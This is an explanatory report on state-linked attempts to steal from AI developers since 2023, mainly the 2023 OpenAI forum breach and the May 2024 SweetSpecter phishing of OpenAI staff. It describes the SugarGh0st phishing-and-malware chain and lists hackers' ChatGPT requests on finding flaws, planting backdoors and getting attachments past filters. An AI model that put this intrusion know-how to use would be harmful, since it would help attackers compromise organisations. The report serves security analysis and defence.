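# Reported state-linked targeting of AI developers and AI researchers since 2023

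## What states could want from AI developers, and how attacks are attributed

State-linked targeting of AI developers covers attempts by hackers, company insiders and rival firms with ties to a government to obtain what AI companies and researchers keep private. "State-linked" is a broad term that applies when a named source says that a government runs or employs the people involved, or that their work serves its aims. Since 2023, security firms, journalists, prosecutors and government agencies have disclosed a small number of these attempts. Most involve suspected links to China, and most of the targets are American, though Chinese developers have been targets too.

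For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from companies, government and civil society ranked the most pressing work in AI security. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring the firm business. The ranking reflects the participants' concerns and does not measure how many attacks have occurred.

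### What is worth taking

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which the training process sets. A study of weight security by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained that the file is attractive to thieves because it contains the result of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. By one estimate, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief also needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Developers keep weights on the servers that train and run their models. The files run to terabytes,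 which helps defenders a little because such large transfers are easier to notice.

RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model and one arguable one, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025. It also warns that stolen weights could come without any of the safeguards that a developer builds around its model.

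Source code is the software that prepares the data, trains the model and serves it to users. It is stored in shared repositories and on developers' machines. A complete training pipeline can be tens of thousands of lines long, and a competitor who copies it doesn't have to write and debug it.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models. This knowledge is found in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of staff. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would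 not have gained a model, but could have made any language model they trained far more usable.

Estimates of algorithmic progress indicate how much a state could gain by stealing a developer's training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of nearly three per year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a later analysis of frontier models, estimates a factor of about six. On either figure, a developer whose methods are a year behind needs several times as much computing power for the same result. But training methods are of little use without chips, data and engineers, so stealing them would most help a country or company that already builds large models.

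Good ideas in this field are also often short enough to explain in a conversation. Participants in the workshop behind the RAND study pointed out that the attention mechanism, central to nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They ranked human intelligence gathering, meaning recruitment, bribery and ordinary conversation, as the most serious threat to such knowledge.

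A company's plans and internal discussions show which projects it is backing, what has failed, when it will release a model and who knows what. They are in email, messaging systems, internal forums and shared documents, which many more employees can open than can access the model weights. They may contain algorithmic secrets, and they also help an attacker choose whom to approach next and write a message that person will believe.

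Customer data includes account details, uploaded files and the text of conversations with a chatbot. Developers keep it in their product databases and sometimes with outside suppliers. An intelligence service might want to read what an official or an engineer at an arms manufacturer has typed into a chatbot, even if it has little interest in the AI itself.

Knowledge of government policy lies mostly outside the laboratories, with officials, former officials, think tanks and the companies' policy staff. Advance word of chip export controls or new rules would let a foreign government or its companies prepare. *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026) describes one operation with this purpose.

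States have far more resources than other thieves. On RAND's scale of attackers, a standard operation by a leading state service involves roughly 100 specialists working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 of these a year. A top-priority operation might involve 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against top-priority operations.

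### An attack on a developer, or with its product

News reports often group attacks on AI developers with attacks that use a developer's product against somebody else. For instance, *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), from the security company Trend Micro, describes a China-aligned group, Earth Krahang, that used generative AI to improve its code for exploiting software flaws. This use is not evidence that the group wanted anything from the company that made the AI, so cases like this fall outside the subject. Distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a borderline case. It works through the product, but it extracts the developer's own achievement, so it belongs with the attacks on developers.

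*Cyber Threats to Elections*, a lexicon for American intelligence analysts from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, uses "targeted" to imply an attempt, however far it got. A company can therefore truthfully report that a foreign group targeted it even if all that happened was that a filter blocked an email. In the lexicon, a system is "compromised" once the intruder has gained a foothold, for example by installing malware, and "exploited" once the intruder has used that foothold, for example to collect data. The step that matters most for a laboratory is exfiltration, the transfer of information out of the victim's systems.

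### How analysts decide who did it

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an attack, together with the evidence for it. It may identify a machine, the person at the keyboard or the party ultimately responsible, a distinction Lin draws in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. Tracing an attack from the machine to the responsible party is hard because a server in Shanghai may belong to a company whose customer is in another country, and a hacker in Shanghai may work for a ministry, for a contractor or independently.

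Much of the public evidence comes from threat-intelligence firms, which track attackers mostly through what they see on their customers' systems. Their analysts start by grouping incidents that share tools, servers or targets into an activity cluster, which they can track without knowing who the attackers are. *Threat Attribution Framework* (Hilt) describes how Trend Micro does this. Analysts sort the evidence by adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. They grade each item from A to F for its source's reliability and from 1 to 6 for its own credibility, with A1 the best grade. They then build the strongest rival explanation they can and test it against the same evidence. If they can't rule it out, they don't raise their confidence, and the cluster keeps a provisional name.

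Malware is often the best clue. A custom-made loader, a program that brings in further malicious code, scores A2 in Trend Micro's scheme, because somebody had to write it and groups tend to keep using what they have written. But Recorded Future's *China’s Evolution into a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) found that Chinese state-sponsored groups share malware and exploits, probably because common suppliers develop them. A familiar tool may therefore point to several groups rather than one, and if it has leaked or is for sale, it may not even narrow the attack down to those groups. Groups also pass on access to systems they have broken into. According to Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026), this complicates attribution further, because the traces of the break-in come from a different group than the one that carried out the theft.

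Investigators can link attacks when an operator carelessly reuses servers. An internet address alone is weak evidence. Trend Micro rates it D4 because attackers rent, share and abandon addresses. Many also route their traffic through a hop point, an intermediary machine they have bought or broken into, so the victim sees someone else's address.

The Cipher Brief's *Attribution Beyond Reasonable Doubt* lists traces that a programmer's language can leave in a program, including the language setting of the compiler (the tool that turns code into a program), a repeated spelling mistake and text typed on a Cyrillic keyboard. These traces are easy to fake, since anyone can paste a few words of Chinese or Russian into a file. In Global Security Mag's *Why Attribution of Cyber Attacks is a Puzzle*, researchers at one security firm describe proving that a telling clue was a "false flag", planted to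 mislead.

The same researchers put more trust in working hours, because the times at which operators start, take breaks and stop are tiring to fake for months. But these hours only indicate a time zone, and Beijing is in the same one as Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. Office hours also don't show that an operator works for a state, since freelancers can keep them too.

Analysts also consider whose interests an attacker's choice of victims would serve. A group's pursuit of the same sector for years is some evidence of its purpose. Trend Micro grades such a pattern B2 but cautions that it does not identify an actor by itself. The choice of victims is a poorer guide than usual when the targets are AI laboratories, because many kinds of attacker could want the same files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts interest in model weights from actors ranging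 from amateur hackers to nation-states, and a commercial rival would want much the same files as a spy.

Governments look at the same traces and can add intercepted communications and human sources, but they seldom make this evidence public. In October 2016, American agencies formally blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. *State Responsibility & Attribution of Cyber Intrusions* (Banks, 2017) points out that their statement offered no evidence. The practice has only partly changed. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found in 2023 that only some government attributions mention evidence or give a degree of likelihood.

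A security firm may word an attribution vaguely because of commercial pressure, even when its evidence is strong. A February report carried by Claims Journal (2026), based on two unnamed people, said that Palo Alto Networks had toned down its findings on a large hacking campaign. A draft connected the hackers to Beijing, but the published version described a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia". The two people said the change followed news that China had banned the company's software. It is also common to blame states too readily. SC Media's *Nation-State Threat Actors Explained* complains that people attach the "nation-state" label to any technically sophisticated intrusion.

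### A scale for the evidence of a state link

The evidence varies so much between cases that it helps to grade them. The grades cover only the link to a government, since a theft can be certain even when its sponsor is unknown.

- **Proved in court.** A judge or jury has heard the evidence and the defence's answer to it. What the verdict covers matters, since a conviction for stealing trade secrets need not establish that a government asked for them. An indictment does not reach this grade.
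- **Asserted by a government.** An agency, minister or prosecutor names a state or its agents. The evidence may be excellent, but outsiders usually can't check it.
- **Assessed by a security firm with stated confidence.** The firm says how sure it is and normally publishes some of the technical evidence, so that other analysts can test it.
- **Suspected.** A victim, a journalist's source or an analyst thinks a state was involved, without a formal assessment.
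- **Believed absent.** Those who looked into the case think that the culprit acted without a government.

The second and third grades are sometimes in the wrong order, because a firm's detailed assessment can be more convincing than a ministry's one-sentence statement.

Within each grade, the wording of an attribution affects what it claims. "State-sponsored" means that a government pays for, directs or knowingly supports the work. "China-aligned" is weaker. It means that the activity fits Chinese interests, but leaves open whether anyone in Beijing ordered it. Trend Micro described a cluster that still had only a provisional name as "aligned with China's broader strategic interests". "China-based" refers only to location. The German institute MERICS (2023) found considerable evidence of government links for many Chinese hacking groups, but did not find clear ties for all of them.

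The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, describes the companies' conduct without hedging. It describes the state's role more cautiously, as "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker claim than saying the government directed the campaigns, and the agencies call even awareness only likely.

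### The cases

- **2023:** an intruder gets into OpenAI's internal discussion forum.
- **May 2024:** OpenAI employees are the targets of phishing emails, deceptive messages meant to make them open a harmful file; analysts call the activity SweetSpecter and link it to China.
- **Late 2024 to 2026:** Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale, according to the September 2026 advisory.
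- **2025 to 2026:** hackers pose as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal policy experts' logins, as Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports.
- **Various dates since 2023:** hackers break into universities and research institutes that hold AI work.
- **Various dates since 2023:** employees of AI companies and applicants for jobs there come under suspicion of spying.
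- **Various dates since 2023:** Chinese AI developers come under attack, and attackers from countries other than China take an interest in AI.

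## The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal discussion forum

Early in 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of how its technology works. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, when Cade Metz reported it in the New York Times. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the full article as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

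Metz's two anonymous sources, who knew about the incident, said the details came from an online forum where employees talked about OpenAI's latest technologies. The hacker did not get into the systems where the company builds and houses its AI. The Star's shorter reprint, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, adds in a photo caption that the breach did not reveal the code behind those systems.

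OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board of directors. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the two people, the executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and so did not see a threat to national security. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* gives this belief as the reason they did not go to law enforcement.

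OpenAI has confirmed part of this on the record. A spokesperson told Fox Business (*Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*) that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" and had told its board and employees in 2023. OpenAI gave TechRepublic almost the same statement. The statement doesn't identify the hacker or what they took, so the belief that no government was involved is public only through Metz's two sources. The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright when it published Metz's article, which disclosed the lawsuit, but OpenAI's confirmation leaves little reason to doubt that the breach happened.

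The breach is therefore not a known state attack. It belongs in the lowest grade on the scale of evidence for a state link, "believed absent", which here reflects OpenAI's own belief.

The breach still comes up in discussions of Chinese espionage, partly because a hurried reader of the original story could easily conclude that China was the suspect. The headline mentioned China alongside the theft. Metz reported that some employees feared a foreign adversary such as China could steal the company's technology, and he called fears of a Chinese link to such hacks "not unreasonable". His example was a different attack, in which Chinese hackers used Microsoft's systems to get at federal government networks.

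The employees' argument in GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* is also a serious reason to cite the case. They reasoned that if a private individual could breach the company's systems, so could a country like China. This is a reasonable inference about OpenAI's defences in early 2023, since a state service has more people, time and money than one hacker, but it is not evidence that any state tried.

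### What a discussion forum can give away

Nobody has said publicly how many conversations the hacker read, which ones, or how long the access lasted. The timing suggests the conversations could have been valuable. ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its architecture or training method. Competitors were trying to work out how OpenAI had built these models, and OpenAI's employees were discussing their latest work on the forum.

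Conversations can be more informative than code in some respects, because they may cover why a team chose the method in its code, what it tried before and which results it doesn't trust. Failed experiments are particularly useful to a competitor, who can avoid repeating them. Each one may have taken weeks of work and a lot of computing power, and companies rarely publish them. A single thread may also contain an important new idea in full.

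A forum also shows whom employees go to with questions and what they call projects internally. This information would help an attacker write phishing emails later or find employees worth recruiting.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the company's practices, says OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Some employees worried that a determined outsider could find crucial information there. OpenAI told Reuters that it has restricted access to sensitive work and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls. It's unclear whether the forum breached in 2023 was on Slack.

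The same five people said that the size and complexity of OpenAI's main code repository may once have deterred attackers, but that AI agents can now sift through that much material. Similarly, someone who copied thousands of forum posts in 2023 would have needed expertise to find the few that mattered, but a model could now do much of that work. Many of the ideas in those posts will be out of date or public by now, though.

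A private individual could not have trained a leading model with these details, but an established AI developer might have used them. Whether the hacker shared them therefore matters at least as much as who the hacker was, but there is no public information about whether they were shared.

### The Aschenbrenner memo

Metz reported that after the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems more capable than people.

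Aschenbrenner had given his own account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights and key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. He shared it with a few colleagues and members of the leadership, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later there was "a major security incident", and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said the board then pressed the leadership about security, that the leadership was unhappy with him, and that the human resources department gave him an official warning. By his account, someone from that department told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

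OpenAI's reply to Metz is hard to reconcile with this sequence. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said the company had dealt with the forum breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, he could hardly have written an internal memo a few weeks before the breach. Her statement appears in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser but not in the copy in The Star. It fits the other dates, since executives told employees about the breach in April 2023 and OpenAI did not announce the superalignment team, of which Aschenbrenner was an early member, until that July.

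Aschenbrenner may have meant a different incident, later in 2023, that OpenAI has not disclosed, or he may have misremembered the order of events. He did not identify the incident in the interview, and a footnote to Patel's transcript says only that an item once linked at that point was the wrong one. Metz took the remark as an allusion to the forum breach, and Bourgeois said that Aschenbrenner had mischaracterised that breach. There is too little evidence to say that a second major incident took place, but the memo may not have been a response to the forum breach.

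The reasons for his dismissal are also disputed. In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said such sharing was normal at OpenAI and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human brain can) by 2027 or 2028.

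He said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because he had already received a warning over the memo. Transformer's headline, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, slightly simplifies his account, in which the alleged leak was the main claim against him and there were further complaints. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. A month later, Bourgeois told Metz that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". No public document resolves the contradiction between the two accounts.

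Aschenbrenner now has a financial stake in his view of AI's importance, but he acquired it after writing the memo. Fortune (2025) reported that soon after he left OpenAI, he published a widely read manifesto on the future of AI and turned it into the investment thesis of a hedge fund. Other employees were also worried about security. According to the five people in the Reuters report, some had raised concerns with top executives and the board even before ChatGPT launched, arguing that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily.

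Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security in 2024, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict the critics, who complained that the protection was inadequate. In August 2026, according to AsiaOne, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. All this makes it more plausible that a foreign government could have done the same thing as the 2023 hacker, but it doesn't show that one was behind that breach.

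### How much harm the theft could have done

Metz also reported the view that a theft of AI technology would have done little damage at the time. Daniela Amodei, the president and a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the Times in June 2024 that Anthropic's latest technology would not be a major risk if someone stole its designs or shared them freely. On whether it could be hugely harmful in someone else's hands, she said, "No, probably not". She said it might later speed something up for a bad actor, but called this very speculative.

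Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others over the previous year supported this position, finding that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Meta was already giving away the designs of its own systems because it believed the dangers were slim and that openness helped engineers everywhere find and fix problems. If people can download a capable model for free, stealing a similar one does not make them much more dangerous.

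Amodei was describing the models of 2024, and AI has advanced too much since then to assume her answer holds for today's models. She was also talking only about misuse, and there are other possible harms. A foreign developer who read OpenAI's forum would have been more interested in improving its own models than in misuse. Metz noted that Chinese companies were already making systems nearly as powerful as the leading American ones. They therefore had less to learn from OpenAI, but they also had the engineers to use whatever they learned.

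In the same article, Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Barack Obama, argued that even unlikely scenarios deserve serious attention if their impact would be high. That is a good reason to protect future models, but it is little help in judging what the hacker gained from the forum in 2023.

### The decision not to tell the FBI

OpenAI's reasons for not telling the public were fairly good. Customers and partners had lost nothing they needed to protect, and the breach predated the reporting duties that now apply to some AI developers. Announcing the breach would also have alerted other hackers that the forum was worth attacking. But the company could have informed the FBI privately.

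The reason for not doing so, that the hacker was a private individual, is less convincing. OpenAI could examine its own logs, the account or flaw the hacker had used, and any messages the hacker had sent. That evidence might have been enough to show how the hacker got in, what they opened and possibly their name, but it would have revealed much less about whom they worked for or talked to. A private individual can be a freelancer paid by an intelligence service, or can steal something alone and sell it to one afterwards, so having "no known ties" did not rule out a link to a state.

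The FBI could have investigated further and was best placed to find any link to a state. With court orders, it can demand records from the companies that provide a suspect's email, servers and payment accounts, and search the suspect's devices for copies of the stolen material. It can also check whether the same servers were used in attacks on other victims, and ask intelligence agencies whether they know the person. Any of this might have strengthened or overturned OpenAI's conclusion, but the executives used the apparent absence of a state link as a reason not to consult the FBI.

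OpenAI may have had better grounds for not telling the FBI than the public knows. If it had identified the hacker and had good reason to think they acted alone, the FBI might have added very little. An investigation would also have taken up employees' time and increased the risk of a leak, and it might never have led to an arrest if the hacker lived abroad. Still, those drawbacks seem small next to the value of an independent check, especially since OpenAI had an interest in concluding that the hacker acted alone. A state-backed breach would have been far more embarrassing.

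OpenAI now describes the stakes differently. In November 2026, its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that protecting the company's technology, data and people was "a matter of national importance". ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that federal agents had arrested one of the company's engineers in October and charged him with hiding a recorder in the room to capture sensitive conversations about its technology. According to AsiaOne, he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. A company's logs are unlikely to show a relationship like that, because most of it takes place outside the company's systems.

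## The May 2024 phishing emails to OpenAI staff

In May 2024, hackers posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help emailed malware to a small number of OpenAI employees. OpenAI says the attempt failed. Analysts outside the company tentatively linked the attack to Chinese-speaking hackers.

Most public information about the emails comes from OpenAI and Proofpoint, a company that sells email security and tracks attackers. Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, published on 16 May according to Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024), describes the email, the malware and the likely motive, but does not identify the recipients' organisation. OpenAI identified its own employees as targets on 9 October, in a report on the misuse of its models that it announced in *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024).

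### Matching the two accounts

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected directly to a single leading American AI organisation. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) mentions emails to "a small number" of employees. Neither company explicitly says that OpenAI was Proofpoint's unnamed organisation, but it almost certainly was. Both describe a May 2024 attack by the same activity cluster, SweetSpecter, with the same malware and an attachment of the same name. OpenAI also reproduces the email and credits Proofpoint for the image.

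It is less clear whether the hackers wrote to anyone outside OpenAI. Proofpoint opened its account by saying that the campaign targeted organisations in academia, private industry and government service, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than ten targets connected to one organisation. Some recipients may have worked at a university or in government and collaborated with OpenAI, or Proofpoint may have worded its opening loosely. Dark Reading also wrote of experts in companies, government agencies and academia, and Proofpoint's analyst Selena Larson named the same three sectors on an August podcast, The CyberWire's *AI* (2024), though she qualified this with "potentially". Neither Proofpoint nor OpenAI gives any detail about targets other than the people connected to the one organisation.

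OpenAI learned of the campaign in May, when an outside "credible source" reported seeing SweetSpecter send malicious emails to employees' corporate and personal accounts. Proofpoint is the obvious candidate because it supplied the image, but it mainly filters email for organisations and would not normally see messages to personal accounts. The information about those accounts may have come from Yahoo, which runs a large personal email service and whose security team Proofpoint thanked for helping with the investigation. This is a guess, as OpenAI has not named its source.

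### From the email to the malware

The hackers wrote from a free email account. They may have found their targets' addresses with a web search, since Proofpoint noted that almost all the recipients' addresses in the group's campaigns appeared to be public.

The sender of the phishing email claimed to have had problems with an AI tool they were using for work and to have put the details in an attached file, as Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* reported. The sender asked the recipient either to answer some questions about the problem or to forward the questions to the relevant technical staff, according to Dark Reading.

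The story was plausible because OpenAI had a very large number of users, some of whom do write to any employee they can find. The request to forward the questions could also have helped the hackers. A recipient who couldn't answer them might have sent the attachment to an engineer, who would then have received it from a colleague instead of a stranger.

The attachment was a compressed folder called "some problems.zip". It contained a Windows shortcut, a small file that normally opens a program or document but can also carry commands. If the recipient clicked on the shortcut, it started a script that opened a Word document listing what looked like error and service messages from ChatGPT, so the recipient saw roughly what the email had promised. In the background, the script decrypted and started the malware, SugarGh0st, with the help of a legitimate programming tool. It also changed a Windows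 setting so that the malware would start again whenever the user logged in. The attack did not require an undiscovered flaw in Windows.

SugarGh0st is a remote access trojan (RAT), malware that lets an outsider control an infected computer. Cisco's threat-intelligence team, Talos, analysed an earlier version in November 2023. That version recorded everything the user typed. It could also take screenshots, use the computer's camera, move the mouse, search for files and send them to the hackers' server, and run any command the hackers chose. It tried to connect to the server every ten seconds, and it could erase Windows logs that investigators might use.

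The version in the May 2024 emails accepted fewer commands, though Proofpoint doesn't list which ones the hackers removed. It recorded keystrokes and sent data out the same way as before. OpenAI says it could also take screenshots and run commands. It's unclear whether it could still use the camera or erase logs.

An infected laptop would probably not have given the hackers OpenAI's model weights, because the files are so large. But the hackers could have seen what the employee read and typed, including passwords. They could also have copied session cookies, the tokens that keep a user logged in, and used the employee's accounts without a password. With the right employee's Slack and GitHub accounts, they might have reached research documentation. The malware was therefore better suited to stealing algorithmic secrets, internal plans and source code than a finished model.

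### What happened to the emails

OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed the hackers had targeted and found that the company's security controls had stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. No outsider has confirmed this, but OpenAI could check it fairly easily in its own email records, and there is no apparent reason to doubt it.

OpenAI's filters don't cover the emails sent to employees' personal accounts. OpenAI does not say whether those emails arrived, whether anyone opened the attachment, or whether its security team examined any personal computers. The summary in OpenAI's full report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), calls the phishing of both personal and corporate addresses unsuccessful. The security team may have based this on what employees told it, but the only evidence OpenAI gives concerns corporate email. Press coverage did not point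 out that the evidence was narrower than the claim. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, reported that the attempt was unsuccessful and then quoted OpenAI's sentence about corporate email.

It is still more likely than not that the hackers got nothing. They wrote to only a few people, and OpenAI spoke to those it knew about. Personal email services also have filters. SugarGh0st runs only on Windows, so anyone who opened the attachment on a phone or a Mac would have been safe. But the Word document was meant to keep victims from noticing anything, so an employee who had opened the attachment at home might honestly have told the security team that nothing had happened. People also log in to work accounts from their own computers, so an infection at home could have given the hackers access to OpenAI's systems.

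In the terms of the American intelligence lexicon, SweetSpecter targeted OpenAI's employees, and there is no public evidence that it compromised any of them.

### The group's ChatGPT accounts

While investigating the campaign's servers and other infrastructure, OpenAI found and banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure. It said the accounts "likely" belonged to SweetSpecter, based on a credible source's assessment. OpenAI (2025) described a more direct link between a ChatGPT account and a phishing campaign a year later, in a case involving other hackers whose activity fitted Chinese intelligence requirements. Somebody had reportedly used the same email address to register a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages.

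OpenAI published twelve examples of requests from the SweetSpecter accounts. Several were about finding weak points. The users asked about vulnerabilities in various applications, particular known flaws, and which content management systems (the software that runs many websites) are popular abroad. They also asked how people build tools that scan the whole internet and how to find computers with an outdated version of Log4j, widely used software with a notorious security flaw.

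Other requests were closer to an actual break-in. One user asked how to use a database-attack tool to plant a backdoor on a server, and another wanted help exploiting a prominent car manufacturer's infrastructure. The users also asked ChatGPT to debug code for automatically texting numbers the attackers chose.

The remaining examples were about deceiving people. The users asked which themes would interest government employees and what to name an attachment so that filters wouldn't block it. They also had ChatGPT write variations on a job recruitment message. The emails to OpenAI's staff took the same kind of work, but OpenAI doesn't say that anyone used these accounts to prepare them.

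None of the twelve examples concerns how AI models work or the people who build them. Together with the group's other activity, they suggest that it had broad interests and regarded OpenAI as one target among several. OpenAI says the group was phishing governments around the world while it was targeting OpenAI's employees. Proofpoint had seen only a handful of SugarGh0st campaigns since November 2023, and the earlier targets included an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a government organisation in South Asia. Most of the other decoy documents that Cisco Talos collected from attacks with this malware were scanned government papers, many connected with foreign ministries and embassies.

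The ChatGPT requests are weaker evidence than the choice of targets, however. OpenAI published only some of the requests, sorted into categories of hacking activity, so it might have left out any questions about how to train a model. Hackers planning to break into OpenAI also had good reason not to discuss their plans with ChatGPT, because the company could read what they typed.

OpenAI concluded that its 2024 models had not given the group any abilities it couldn't have found in public sources. By the last quarter of 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), AI was making hackers more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware. The evidence that the group was interested in OpenAI itself comes from the emails, not from its use of ChatGPT.

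### What the hackers may have wanted

Proofpoint thought the hackers were likely after non-public information about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It thought so because the email referred to a particular AI tool and asked for "technical personnel", and because the hackers targeted only a very small number of AI experts. Proofpoint also said it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

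The email's wording is weak evidence of what the hackers were looking for, because posing as a ChatGPT user is a good way to get an OpenAI employee to open an attachment, whatever the sender is after. Cisco Talos found that hackers who used SugarGh0st against Uzbekistan's foreign ministry sent a document about an Uzbek presidential decree, presumably to get officials to open it rather than to learn about the decree.

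The request for technical personnel is a slightly better clue, because it would have brought the hackers closer to engineers, who are more likely than other employees to have access to code and research. Hackers after billing records would have had less reason to ask for technical staff. But the request also fits the story they had invented, since a real user with a technical problem might have asked for the same thing.

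Proofpoint's best evidence is the choice of targets. Axios noted that phishing campaigns are rarely so precise. Criminals who want money usually write to far more people and have no special reason to pick a few experts at one AI company. SugarGh0st also suits espionage, because it lets hackers watch a computer and copy its files. The targets and the tool together make it likely that the hackers wanted to spy on OpenAI in particular.

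The hackers may have wanted to know how OpenAI builds its models, or they may have wanted diplomats' conversations with ChatGPT, since they spend much of their time on foreign ministries. The first explanation would be more likely if the recipients designed training runs, and the second if they managed user accounts. Proofpoint calls the recipients experts, but neither company says what they worked on. The hackers may not have known exactly either, since they asked the recipients to pass the questions on.

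Proofpoint's "likely" is reasonable on this evidence, but it isn't a firm conclusion. On the podcast in August, Larson spoke more tentatively of the "potential" for state adversaries to use espionage to advance their own AI development, and said Proofpoint had not attributed the campaign to a specific actor.

The hackers do not seem to have put much effort into the campaign. Proofpoint described the malware and the method of delivery as technically unsophisticated. The shortcut file was nearly identical to files that Cisco Talos had published six months earlier, so security companies had had plenty of time to learn to recognise it. The visible activity was far smaller in scale than RAND's standard operation by a leading state service. This may be a poor guide to how much the hackers wanted OpenAI's secrets, because even well-equipped groups often try simple tools first and save their best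 ones for targets that resist. However, nobody has reported a more serious attempt by these hackers on OpenAI.

### The Reuters report of 8 May 2024

Proofpoint also pointed to the timing. On 8 May 2024, Reuters reported that the American government was considering new limits on China's access to AI. According to the story, carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, the Commerce Department might restrict exports of proprietary models, whose developers keep the software and training data secret. The department was far from finalising a proposal, and the restrictions would probably have covered only unreleased models.

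Proofpoint suggested that if the United States cut Chinese organisations off from this technology, hackers aligned with China might target the people who had access to it. It said only that the campaign coincided with the report of the American plans. Dark Reading wrote that the attempt to steal AI secrets came "following" reports of those plans, which makes it sound as if the news prompted the attempt.

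The Reuters story, published on 8 May, is very unlikely to have prompted the campaign. According to Proofpoint's list, analysts first observed the zip file, the shortcut, the script and the fake ChatGPT error messages that same day, so the hackers would have had only hours to read the story, choose their targets, write the email and assemble the malicious files.

Some evidence also suggests earlier preparation. The malware contacted its operators through a web domain created in March 2024, and Cisco Talos recorded computers looking up that domain until 21 April. The hackers may have set it up for other victims, so this doesn't prove that they were already planning to email OpenAI's staff in March. Proofpoint also found the internal version number 2024.2 in the malware but doesn't interpret it. The number may refer to February 2024, because earlier copies of SugarGh0st contained a code made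 up of a month and a year.

These dates are compatible with a weaker version of Proofpoint's idea, in which the hackers may have been reacting to American restrictions in general. By May 2024, the US government had spent about two years limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023) had reported the previous June that the government was also considering limits on Chinese companies' use of such chips through foreign cloud services. ChatGPT was not officially available in mainland China, although VOA Learning English reported that many companies and engineers there reached OpenAI's services through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

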